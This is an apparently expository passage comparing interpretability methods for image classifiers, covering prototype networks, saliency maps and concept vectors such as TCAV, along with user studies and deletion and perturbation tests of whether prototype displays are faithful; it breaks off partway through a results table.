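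Suppose the prototype is the closest patch in the training photographs, another male's shoulder with the vector (4,1,0). Its squared distance is 1 from the new bird's shoulder and at least 17 from the other three locations. A person can see that the two shoulders are similar without naming what they share, but can't tell whether the colour or the darkness makes them similar. Unlike a ProtoPNet, this network never computes the distance, so the match only describes the network's features.

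### Class activation maps and similarity maps

The saliency map in this example is a class activation map, which Bolei Zhou and others introduced in 2016. Its value for class $c$ at location $i$ is

$$M_c(i) = w_c \cdot h_i ,$$

the dot product of the class weight vector and the patch vector. The average of the map, plus the constant, is the logit. If the class weight vector counts as a prototype, as Boubekki and Clemmensen propose, then a class activation map is also the similarity map for that prototype. What it lacks is a picture of the prototype, since a weight vector doesn't come from a photograph.

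The similarity maps of a ProtoPNet are also saliency maps, but each belongs to one prototype part instead of a whole class. To see where the evidence for a species lies, a person has to combine ten of these maps, weighted by the final layer. Every location in a class activation map affects the logit, but ProtoPNet uses only the highest value in each similarity map, so a second bright spot could disappear without changing the score.

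Class activation maps require a single linear layer after pooling. Grad-CAM, a generalisation by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and others, replaces the class weights with average derivatives:

$$\alpha_d = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_{i,d}}, \qquad G_c(i) = \max\Big(0, \sum_d \alpha_d\, h_{i,d}\Big),$$

where $h_{i,d}$ is the value of channel $d$ at location $i$. With a single linear layer, $\alpha_d$ is the class weight divided by 49, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map on a different scale and without its negative values.

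Derivatives can mislead when a response has levelled off. If a logit rises by 1 as redness goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its derivative at a redness of 4 is zero, as if red didn't matter. Integrated gradients, another saliency method, avoids this by averaging the derivative along a path from a baseline image $x_0$ to the real image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x_{0,j})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x_0 + t(x-x_0)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt .$$

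From a baseline of 0, the average derivative in the example is 1/4, and multiplying it by 4 recovers the full effect of 1. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a common choice, the difference $x_j - x_{0,j}$ is zero for every black pixel, so the method assigns no importance to a blackbird's plumage.

However it is computed, a saliency map scores locations in an image, and different properties can share a location. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, give the example of a golf ball, whose dimples and round shape cover the same pixels. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, write that a saliency map cannot locate general properties such as contrast or lighting, and may distract people from them. Saliency maps also have trouble with evidence that is missing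 from the image.

Saliency maps are still useful for finding problems that nobody expected. In one example from Alqaraawi and colleagues, a map for the label "train" highlighted the lines below the train, which suggests that the network had learned to detect rails. Researchers could test for this with a concept vector only if they already suspected rails. A prototype of a train on its track would look reasonable, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

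### How TCAV tests a named property

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept vectors and a test called TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart using the network's activations at that layer. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

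If $a$ is the list of activations that a zebra photograph produces in that layer, the sensitivity of the zebra logit $z$ to stripes is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{z(a+\epsilon v)-z(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla z(a)\cdot v .$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If four photographs have sensitivities of 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and 3, the score is 0.75.

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if the pictures within each set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an ImageNet classifier, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras.

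The results that passed included red for fire engines and arms for dumbbells, for which 30 pictures per concept were enough. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". The best argument for concept vectors is that somebody who suspects a network associates aprons with women can test this for the whole class at once. With saliency maps or prototypes, they would have to look through many pictures and judge for themselves.

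Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease. It often mistook the mildest grade for the next one. Using TCAV, they found that a type of aneurysm that is a sign of the more serious grade counted towards the mild one. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance.

The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.1 counts as much as one of 3. In a network with a single linear layer after pooling, the derivative at the last feature map is the same for every image. All the sensitivities for one vector are therefore equal, and the score has to be 0 or 1.

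De Santis and colleagues demonstrated the problem with photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, some of which were tagged with the letter C, T or Z. They trained one network without tags and four with increasing shares of tagged images, then tested all five on wrongly tagged photographs. Networks trained on more tagged images relied more on the tags and made more mistakes. But for the four networks trained with tags, TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the tags, although their importance clearly differed.

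Visual-TCAV combines a concept vector with integrated gradients to map where the concept occurs in a photograph and estimate how much it contributes to the logit. For example, when a classifier mistook an ox for a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the logit.

The network trained only on tagged images had learned to label everything without a C or a T as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag an attribution of almost zero, but somebody had to guess that the tag was worth testing. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients marked the whole image. Real training photographs chosen as prototypes would have been even more misleading, because they would all have shown a zebra and a Z, neither of which was necessary for the zebra label.

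### A point and a direction

Similarity to a prototype vector usually means closeness to a point, whereas a concept vector is a direction. In Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, however, prototypes are effectively directions too. Deformable ProtoPNet gives all patch vectors the same length, so the patch nearest to a prototype is also the one that lies furthest in the prototype's direction. TesNet compares angles, so it uses only the direction of a prototype.

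When distances are ordinary and vectors differ in length, a point and a direction can give completely different results. Suppose the two features are redness and streaks, the prototype is a moderately red shoulder at (2,0), and the concept vector for "red" is (1,0). The best match in each column is in bold.

| Patch | Squared distance from (2,0) | Cosine with (2,0) | Dot product with (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
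| Moderately red, slightly streaked (2,1) | **1** | 0.89 | 2 |
| Very red, no streaks (6,0) | 16 | **1.00** | 6 |
| Very red and heavily streaked (7,7) | 74 | 0.71 | **7** |

Each measure ranks a different patch highest, and which one is right depends on the property. More red may well be stronger evidence for a red-winged blackbird, and a direction captures this. But a direction for bill length ranks the longest bills first, so only a point or a region can represent a bill of medium length.

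There is a closer connection for concept vectors that researchers compute without training a classifier. De Santis and colleagues subtract the centroid of the random pictures, $\mu^-$, from the centroid of the concept pictures, $\mu^+$. For any vector $h$,

$$\|h-\mu^-\|^2 - \|h-\mu^+\|^2 = 2(\mu^+-\mu^-)\cdot h + \|\mu^-\|^2 - \|\mu^+\|^2 .$$

Moving further along this concept vector therefore means becoming more like one centroid relative to the other. The vector in effect depends on two prototypes but is named after only one. If the counterexamples were pictures of orange things, a vector called "red" would represent the difference between red and orange.

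In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of counterexamples affected how well linear classifiers recognized medical concepts in photographs of skin lesions. With random lesions as counterexamples, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Using lesions that experts had marked as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%.

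TCAV also measures how much a concept influences the class score, while closeness to a prototype measures resemblance. Every photographed bird may have an eye that closely matches an eye prototype, but if the weights give eyes no effect on the class score, the sensitivity to "eye" is zero. Prototypes can also reflect influence if they are built by clustering relevance scores instead of features, as in PCX.

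### What the name of a concept can hide

Nicolson and colleagues studied three weaknesses of concept vectors using Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape and texture of every object.

The most serious weakness is entanglement, in which a vector named after one concept also represents another. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant, on a version of the dataset where triangles were the only red objects. TCAV still gave "red" a high score. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so they conclude that it probably didn't use red. They attribute the high score to the vector for "red" also pointing towards triangles. However, a network could give red a slight bonus and still make no mistakes, and TCAV would count a slight bonus as much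 as a large one. TCAV's significance test does little to prevent errors from entanglement, because the red examples are still associated with triangles whichever random pictures serve as counterexamples.

A prototype showing a red triangle would be just as ambiguous, but the viewer could at least see the triangle, which the label "red" leaves out.

Concept vectors from different layers can also contradict each other, which testing a single layer would not reveal. In a ResNet-50, vectors for "striped" recognised striped pictures with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. The vector from the second-to-last convolutional layer suggested that stripes count towards "tiger" and "leopard", while those from earlier layers suggested that they make no difference. In 14% of the combinations of 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest about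 the direction of the effect.

Finally, a concept vector can depend on position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used this dependence deliberately to test whether a network is sensitive to a concept's location. For a network that detects striped triangles on the left of the image, stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while stripes on the right mostly had no significant effect. Concept vectors made this way can provide some information about location, which concept vectors normally leave out.

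They still defend the method, and recommend computing vectors for several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts and checking which locations each vector depends on. Prototypes and saliency maps have equally serious weaknesses, and few of those weaknesses have such specific checks.

### Finding concepts first and naming them later

TCAV tests only the concepts that somebody thinks to test. ACE, a method that Amirata Ghorbani and others introduced in 2019, searches for concepts automatically. It cuts the images of a class into pieces, runs each piece through the network and clusters the resulting activations. One cluster might contain red shoulders and another reeds. ACE then measures the importance of each cluster with a TCAV score.

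ACE combines prototypes with concept vectors. Each cluster is a region of feature space, and the pieces that illustrate it are prototypes in the same sense as the patches of a ProtoConcepts ball. To measure the cluster's importance, ACE turns it into a direction. A viewer sees several patches without a name and has to work out what they share.

CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and others introduced in 2023, replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, as did ICE, a slightly earlier method. It approximates the activations by

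$$A \approx ZW, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; W \ge 0 .$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations of one piece, each row of $W$ is a concept vector, and $Z$ records how much of each concept a piece contains. If the concept vectors are (2,1,0) and (0,0,1), the blackbird's shoulder at (4,2,0) is exactly twice the first. A piece that shows both a shoulder and some reeds can contain both concepts, whereas clustering would have to put it in one group. The black body at (0,4,0) fits neither vector, and the size of the error measures how much the concepts miss. Akpudo and colleagues point out that ACE loses this kind of information when it discards outliers.

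Akpudo and colleagues object that ICE and CRAFT both assume activations are weighted sums of concepts, and that the factorisation can give different concepts each time it runs. Their method, TraNCE, instead finds concepts with a non-linear network and illustrates them with training images chosen by MMD-critic. The user study in *FaCT* (2025) combines all three kinds of explanation by showing each concept through the ten images that activate it most, each overlaid with a map of the pixels responsible.

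The remaining distinction is mostly whether a person chooses the concept in advance. With TCAV, a person names a property and then tests how the network responds to it. ACE and CRAFT start from image patches, which may not include the property somebody cares about. De Santis and colleagues chose named concepts because automatic methods often fail to extract concepts that matter for the task.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, try to obtain named concepts automatically. A language model lists visible attributes of each class, such as a hornbill's yellow beak, and a second model outlines them in the photographs. ConEx computes a concept vector for each attribute from the difference between two centroids, multiplies a map of where the concept occurs by a saliency map, and adds up the results for all concepts. On CUB-200 with a ResNet-50, revealing a photograph's pixels in the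 order given by this map scored 59.5, against 58.1 for the best of eight saliency methods. The score is higher when the most important pixels come first.

However, ConEx's concepts come from a language model's description of the class, not from the network. ConEx also drops concepts that cover too little of the object, which favours a bird's parts over its surroundings. If a network recognises red-winged blackbirds partly by the reeds around them, ConEx could therefore explain its decisions by shoulders and bills. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts which match human ideas may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. That would be good in a classifier, but an explanation should show such correlations when the classifier relies on them.

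### What people learned from saliency maps

Kim and colleagues tested saliency maps in their 2017 paper on TCAV. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom, which was always right for some networks and often wrong for others. They then removed the captions to measure whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

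Nobody in this experiment saw a TCAV score, so although the experiment shows that two types of saliency map failed, it doesn't show that people do better with concept vectors. A score is easy to read, though, and harder to verify. Kim and colleagues checked separately whether the scores were correct by comparing TCAV with the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions.

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested in 2020 whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do with a new image. The 64 participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results and then predicted whether it would find a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples, and this half was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps (p = 0.045).

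This is a small gain, and 60.7% is only slightly above the 57% that someone would have scored by always expecting a mistake, since the network was wrong on eight of the 14 test photographs. People expected it to be right on 67% of the photographs. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the objects it missed.

The maps did change what people noticed. When people saw the maps, 84% of the features they mentioned were things that a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without them. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest also measuring how sensitive the network is to a feature across many images, and they name TCAV as a step towards this.

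Saliency maps can work well for a simpler network. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Marco Ribeiro and others deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing the maps.

### HIVE

Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared prototypes directly with saliency maps in *HIVE*. (Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is a different researcher.) They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For birds, they tested an ordinary network explained with Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heat map.

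In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. They never saw the species' names, so they could not rely on what they knew about birds.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked out of four |
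|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the networks had labelled correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

People believed more than half of the network's wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because explanations made people inclined to accept whatever the network predicted. Prototypes did not remove the bias, but people shown ProtoPNet's explanations believed correct predictions almost 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This was the largest gap of any method tested, compared with five points for Grad-CAM. The ranking is uncertain because each study had 50 people and the standard deviations were between 22 and 36 points.

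Grad-CAM did much better on the distinction task, but only when the network was right. When it was wrong, people found the correct species 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. In another version of the task, they had to pick the species the network had predicted, and they succeeded 53.6% of the time even when it was wrong. The maps therefore helped people identify the network's choice, but not judge whether it was correct. Even when an explanation accurately reflects a wrong decision, viewers need to know enough about birds to see the mistake. Kim and colleagues did not run either of these tests with the prototype networks.

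The comparison is also limited because each method explained a different network, so the figures reflect the networks as well as the explanations. Participants also didn't see the full explanations of the prototype networks. For ProtoPNet, they saw the matching patches without most of the technical details. For ProtoTree, they saw the network's earlier decisions and had to make the last two themselves.

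*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these choices, arguing that HIVE doesn't reflect how the networks classify an image because it hides the similarity values and separates the prototypes by class. It also considers HIVE's detailed ratings unreliable. The objection about hidden information has some force, since anyone who sees a ProtoPNet's complete score sheet can add up the points to find its prediction, though this wouldn't help them judge it. Kim and colleagues had also tried more complete displays in pilot studies and found, for instance, that the whole ProtoTree overwhelmed people. Even the shortened ProtoPNet study took 13.6 minutes on average, twice as long as the Grad-CAM study.

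Participants liked having explanations despite their mistakes. They wanted a network without explanations to be more accurate before they would use it instead, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Recent comparisons

One test compared Visual-TCAV, a concept method, with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, using 60 photographs and two of the networks trained on cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The explanations were used to judge whether the object or the tag was more important, and the answers were correct 98.33% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 71.67% with Grad-CAM and 65.83% with integrated gradients. All the answers came from GPT-5, a language model that can also process images, and not from people. The test must have been added in a later revision, because GPT-5 did not exist when the paper first appeared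 in 2024.

GPT-5 also received more help with Visual-TCAV than with the other two methods. For Visual-TCAV, it saw separate maps for the object and the tag, each with an estimate of the concept's contribution and example pictures. For the others, it saw a single map. GPT-5 answered "Don't know" for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps, which counted as wrong. Without these cases, Grad-CAM's accuracy would be 84%. The remaining gap is still large, and two numbers side by side are plausibly easier to interpret than one blurry map. These results don't show whether people would gain as much.

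In a 2026 user study of ConEx, 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of patches for the same class. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, another automatic method; guessing would give 20%. All three methods show concepts through typical patches, and the study did not include plain saliency maps or a network with built-in prototypes. As in ProDG's user study, participants could succeed by comparing pictures, so the result measures how easy the concepts are to recognise and tell apart. Participants could match a set of patches correctly even if it showed a property that the network ignores.

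## Whether the patch shown is what the decision rested on

ProtoPNet's architecture should rule out explanations that show something the network ignores, because the network computes its scores from the same prototypes that it displays. The argument that its explanations are faithful by construction has four premises:

1. The network computes each class score only from similarities to prototypes.
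2. Each prototype equals the patch vector of a real training image.
3. The highlighted patch of the new photograph produced the similarity.
4. Patches that the network finds similar share what a person sees in common.

If all four premises are true, a person can see from two patches shown side by side why the network decided as it did. The fourth premise depends on human perception, and the next section covers the experiments on it. Researchers can check the other three on the network alone.

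### The last step and the layers before it

The first premise is true, because ProtoPNet's final linear layer receives only each prototype's highest similarity. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes the same last step for prototype networks that measure similarity in different ways.

A complete score sheet is long, though. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2024), Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues count 4,000 numbers behind each class score in a ProtoPNet for 200 species, a similarity and a weight for each of 2,000 prototypes. Training pushes the weights of the 1,990 prototypes from other species towards zero, but small weights can add up. If those prototypes had an average similarity of 0.5 and a weight of −0.001 each, they would subtract about one point, more than the wing contributed on the sparrow's score sheet. In their own network, PixPNet, each species' score is just the sum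 of its ten similarities.

Even a complete sheet doesn't show why the convolutional layers placed the sparrow's head at a squared distance of 0.1 from a prototype. These layers do nearly all of the network's computation, and they are as hard to interpret in ProtoPNet as in an ordinary classifier. The sheet could contain exactly the same numbers if the layers responded to the dry grass around the head instead of the stripes on it.

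### A real vector and a cropped photograph

Projection makes the second premise true of the vectors, except in networks that skip this step, such as AMP and ProtoQuant.

However, a person sees a small piece cropped from the photograph rather than the vector, and that piece shows only part of what can influence the vector. Carmichael and colleagues calculated the mean receptive field, the average share of the image that can influence a patch vector. It was 100% for most of the networks used in earlier prototype studies and lowest for VGG-19, at about 70%. Passing only the cropped head of a sparrow through the network would therefore generally produce a different vector from the one the network computed for that patch in the whole photograph.

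### How ProtoPNet places the box

The same problem affects the new photograph, where a box marks the patch that supposedly produced the similarity. ProtoPNet places this box the same way it crops a prototype from its training photograph. It enlarges the similarity map from 49 locations by smooth interpolation, then uses the top 5% of the values.

Carmichael and colleagues object that this procedure assumes, without justification, that each location of the map corresponds to the same relative position in the photograph. They point out that a network could swap the rows and columns of its feature map. A best match in row 1, column 7, at the top right, would then move to row 7, column 1, at the bottom left. ProtoPNet takes the highest similarity wherever it occurs, so the class scores would stay the same, but the box would move to the opposite corner. The example proves that the box is not part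 of the computation, so the architecture cannot guarantee that it is in the right place, although nobody builds networks like this and ordinary convolutional layers roughly preserve positions.

The box can mislead even if the network preserves positions perfectly. If two distant locations match a prototype almost equally well, the top 5% of the values may lie in both places, and the rectangle then covers everything between them, although the network uses only the higher of the two match scores. The interpolation can also mislead, because it turns 49 measurements into 50,176 pixel values that look as though the method had estimated the importance of every pixel.

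The pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually matter most, so a box there could still be a good approximation. Finding out how misleading it is in practice requires measurement.

### Deleting the pixels that a display marks

If a display marks the right pixels, removing them should lower the similarity. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They ranked the pixels of each photograph by importance, masked the most important ones in steps of 0.1% of the image up to 2%, and measured how much similarity remained at the location of the original match.

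They compared the enlarged similarity map with two attribution methods that trace the similarity back through the convolutional layers to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives of the similarity over several noisy copies of the photograph, and in this version multiplies them by the pixel values. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), by Gautam and others, adapts PCX's backward calculation but starts from a prototype's similarity instead of a logit.

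The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained during the deletions on test photographs, calculated from the areas Xu-Darme and colleagues report. Lower is better, and 100% would mean deleting the marked pixels made no difference.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 74.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
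| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

The enlarged map did worst in every row. It did especially badly for ProtoTree on birds, where masking up to 2% of the photograph, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest, left the match almost intact. That 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area covered by one location of a 7 by 7 grid. The differences are much smaller for ProtoPNet on birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest this is because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so even a random guess would often hit important pixels.

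#### A false impression of background bias

If the box is drawn in the wrong place, a decision based on the bird can appear to be based on the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues took the most important 2% of pixels for each match and counted a miss when fewer than 5% of them fell on the bird. With the enlarged map, 51.9% of ProtoTree's matches in test photographs were misses, which would suggest that the network relies heavily on branches and sky. The share was 14.5% with SmoothGrad and 0.5% with PRP. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, it was between 6% and 9% with all three methods.

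The deletion test supports PRP's much lower figure for ProtoTree, because masking the pixels that PRP marks lowers the similarity far more. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite Gautam and others, who found the opposite error, in which ProtoPNet's display can hide a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark such as a watermark.

#### Needed pixels and sufficient pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletions to 10% of the image. The average similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after PRP had removed less than 2% of the pixels for ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, and about 7% for ProtoTree. They take these percentages to indicate the size of the area that the similarity effectively depends on. If so, the result would support displaying patches, because these areas are far smaller than the theoretical receptive fields.

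But the test shows only that the similarity depends on these pixels, and it may depend on others too. Suppose a patch vector matches a prototype only if the photograph shows both a striped head and dry grass. Deleting either one would remove the whole similarity, so a test that deleted only one would make it look solely responsible. Finding out whether the rest of the photograph matters requires changing what surrounds the marked patch while leaving the patch itself alone.

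### Changing only what lies outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prototype's similarity score depends only on the patch shown. For each test photograph in CUB-200, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. They then changed the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, using derivatives to choose the changes that would lower the similarity most. If the similarity depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

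All four networks in the table use a ResNet-34. The last two columns show the results after Sacha and colleagues retrained the networks to depend less on the surroundings. Each pair of accuracies is for the original and altered photographs.

| Network | Fall in similarity | Accuracy | Fall after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% / 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% / 74.0% |
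| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% / 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% / 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% / 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% / 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% / 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% / 81.5% |

In ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box could reduce the similarity by almost a quarter. The box also moved, though nothing inside it had changed. If the third premise means that the highlighted patch alone produced the similarity, it is therefore false for an ordinary ProtoPNet.

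The changes were chosen to be as harmful as possible and would rarely occur by accident, so the 23.7% loss doesn't measure how much the background contributes to an ordinary prediction. But it does show that the background contributes something. Wide receptive fields are a likely cause, since a ProtoPNet based on VGG-16, which has narrower ones, lost only 7.0%.

The percentages are hard to compare between networks because the networks measure similarity on different scales. If two vectors of length 1 move from a squared distance of 0.1 to 0.2, ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity falls by 25%, from 2.40 to 1.79, while their cosine falls by only 5%, from 0.95 to 0.90. Part of TesNet's advantage may therefore come from its use of angles to measure similarity. The ranking of prototypes does not depend on the scale. After the changes, an average of 13.5 more prototypes of other species ranked above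 the original one in ProtoPNet, but only 2.9 more did in TesNet, so TesNet does seem more robust. It remained so without the special terms in its training objective, which led Sacha and colleagues to credit its similarity function.

#### Training a network to ignore the surroundings

The retraining combined two methods. In the first, the network processed each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's high-similarity region masked. A penalty grew with the difference between the two similarity maps. The second method covered one to six random rectangles with grey, or altered them with noise, in half of the training photographs. For TesNet, using only the second method worked best.

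This changes the network instead of the display, so that the box better shows what the similarity depends on. Accuracy barely fell, though the second pass made training take about 40% longer. ProtoPool hardly improved. Even in the best cases, accuracy was lower on the altered photographs than on the originals, so the surroundings still had some influence on the predictions.

### Smaller receptive fields and their cost

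Training can reduce the influence of distant pixels on a patch vector but can't rule it out. PixPNet prevents pixels beyond a certain distance from having any influence by using a shallower network or taking the patch vectors from an earlier layer, so that each vector has a smaller receptive field. It also displays that receptive field instead of a box from an enlarged map, so a person sees every pixel that could have influenced the vector.

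Carmichael and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy on uncropped bird photographs:

| Underlying network | Mean receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, four blocks | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, four blocks | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13, five blocks | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16, five blocks | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, five blocks | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, three stages | 100% | 81.8% |

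The most accurate version has a receptive field that covers the whole image, so it can't locate anything. Reducing the mean receptive field to about a tenth of the image lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, though some of the loss may come from using a shallower network. Even the smaller field, at 9.7% of the image, is equivalent to a square about 70 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 photograph, which is large enough to contain a head, part of a breast and some background.

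Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training. This can make the reported accuracies too high, so comparisons with them need some caution. Carmichael and colleagues used a separate set of photographs to guide their own training.

#### Restoring pixels instead of deleting them

PixPNet makes an importance map by giving each pixel the highest similarity score of any location whose receptive field contains that pixel. If every receptive field covers the whole image, all pixels get the same value. Such a map can't show where a bird's head is, but it correctly reflects that the architecture doesn't limit which parts of the image the evidence came from.

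Carmichael and colleagues tested these maps by starting with random pixels and restoring the real ones in order of importance. The faster the similarity recovers, the better the map. A score near 1 means the similarity recovers almost immediately.

In a ResNet-18 with a mean receptive field of 15.4%, PixPNet's map scored 0.98, PRP 0.95 and the enlarged similarity map 0.88. In a ResNet-50 with a mean receptive field of 69.8%, the scores were 0.58, 0.34 and 0.42, so PRP did worse than the enlarged map it was supposed to improve. This conflicts with the deletion tests, in which PRP clearly beat the enlarged map with a ResNet-50. The two results come from different networks and different tests, and removing a few pixels from a photograph is not the reverse of adding a few to random noise. Attribution methods can give a better picture than an enlarged map, but this needs to be verified for each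 network. The picture is also a post-hoc explanation of the similarity, even though the similarity is part of the architecture.

Schlinge and colleagues used PRP to display the prototypes when they compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. A side-by-side display made this way depends on a saliency method for both the training photograph and the new one.

### Birds with removable parts

Masking pixels makes a photograph look strange, so the mask itself may cause part of any drop in similarity. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this by using computer-generated birds. They can remove the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail separately and draw the scene again without that part, which leaves no hole in the picture. Half of the training images also have randomly chosen parts removed, so a missing beak is not unusual input for the network.

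The dataset has 50 artificial species, each with a unique combination of parts. To measure how much a part matters, Hesse and colleagues remove it and see how far the logit of the correct species falls. They rank the five parts by this drop and compare the result with the ranking an explanation gives. For ProtoPNet, the importance inside each box is the prototype's similarity times its weight, and the importance outside is zero. Adding these values across the boxes gives the importance of each part.

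ProtoPNet's average rank correlation was −0.52, the lowest of the 21 combinations of network and explanation method with a score on this test, so parts that its explanations ranked higher tended to matter less. Grad-CAM scored 0.10 with an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNet, whose receptive fields were only 33 pixels wide, scored highest among the convolutional networks, at 0.52. This fits the idea that small receptive fields make explanations more accurate, but BagNet also differs from ProtoPNet in other ways. RISE, a saliency method, scored 0.58 with a vision transformer, so a high score doesn't require small receptive fields.

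It is unclear why the correlation is so strongly negative rather than close to zero. The rule that turns boxes into importance scores for parts may be partly responsible, and Hesse and colleagues warn against directly comparing different types of explanation. They also blame poor localisation. Among 1,000 of ProtoPNet's patches in test images, 26.3% touched none of the bird's five removable parts, and 18.5% touched four or all five. A box around a whole bird doesn't show which of its parts matter. Only 51% of the patches touched the same type of part as the prototype's own patch, which may affect whether people would see the two as similar.

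Removing a single background object never lowered the logit by as much as 5%, at least to the two decimal places that Hesse and colleagues report. So the patches without any bird parts, like ProtoTree's display, suggested a reliance on the background that a direct test did not find.

ProtoPNet did better when its boxes only had to include the important parts, without ranking them. Keeping only the parts the explanation marked as important left the prediction unchanged in 91% of the images, and removing those parts changed it in 92%. However, the explanation also marked many parts that made no difference, so some of this success comes from marking too much. The images show simple cartoon birds, and real plumage might give different results.

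### Parts that pass through the network alone

A newer design draws the evidence for each part only from the part it displays. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) work with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between all of them. After a few rounds, the vector for a bird's head can contain information from anywhere in the photograph, as it can in a convolutional network with a large receptive field.

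They first measured how much existing classifiers depend on this exchange by passing each displayed region through the network with all other patches removed. The table gives accuracy on CUB-200. ProtoPNet here uses a transformer in place of its convolutional layers. The last row is their own network, IsoPartFormer, which processes each part alone except where they restore the full exchange for comparison.

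| Classifier | Full exchange | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
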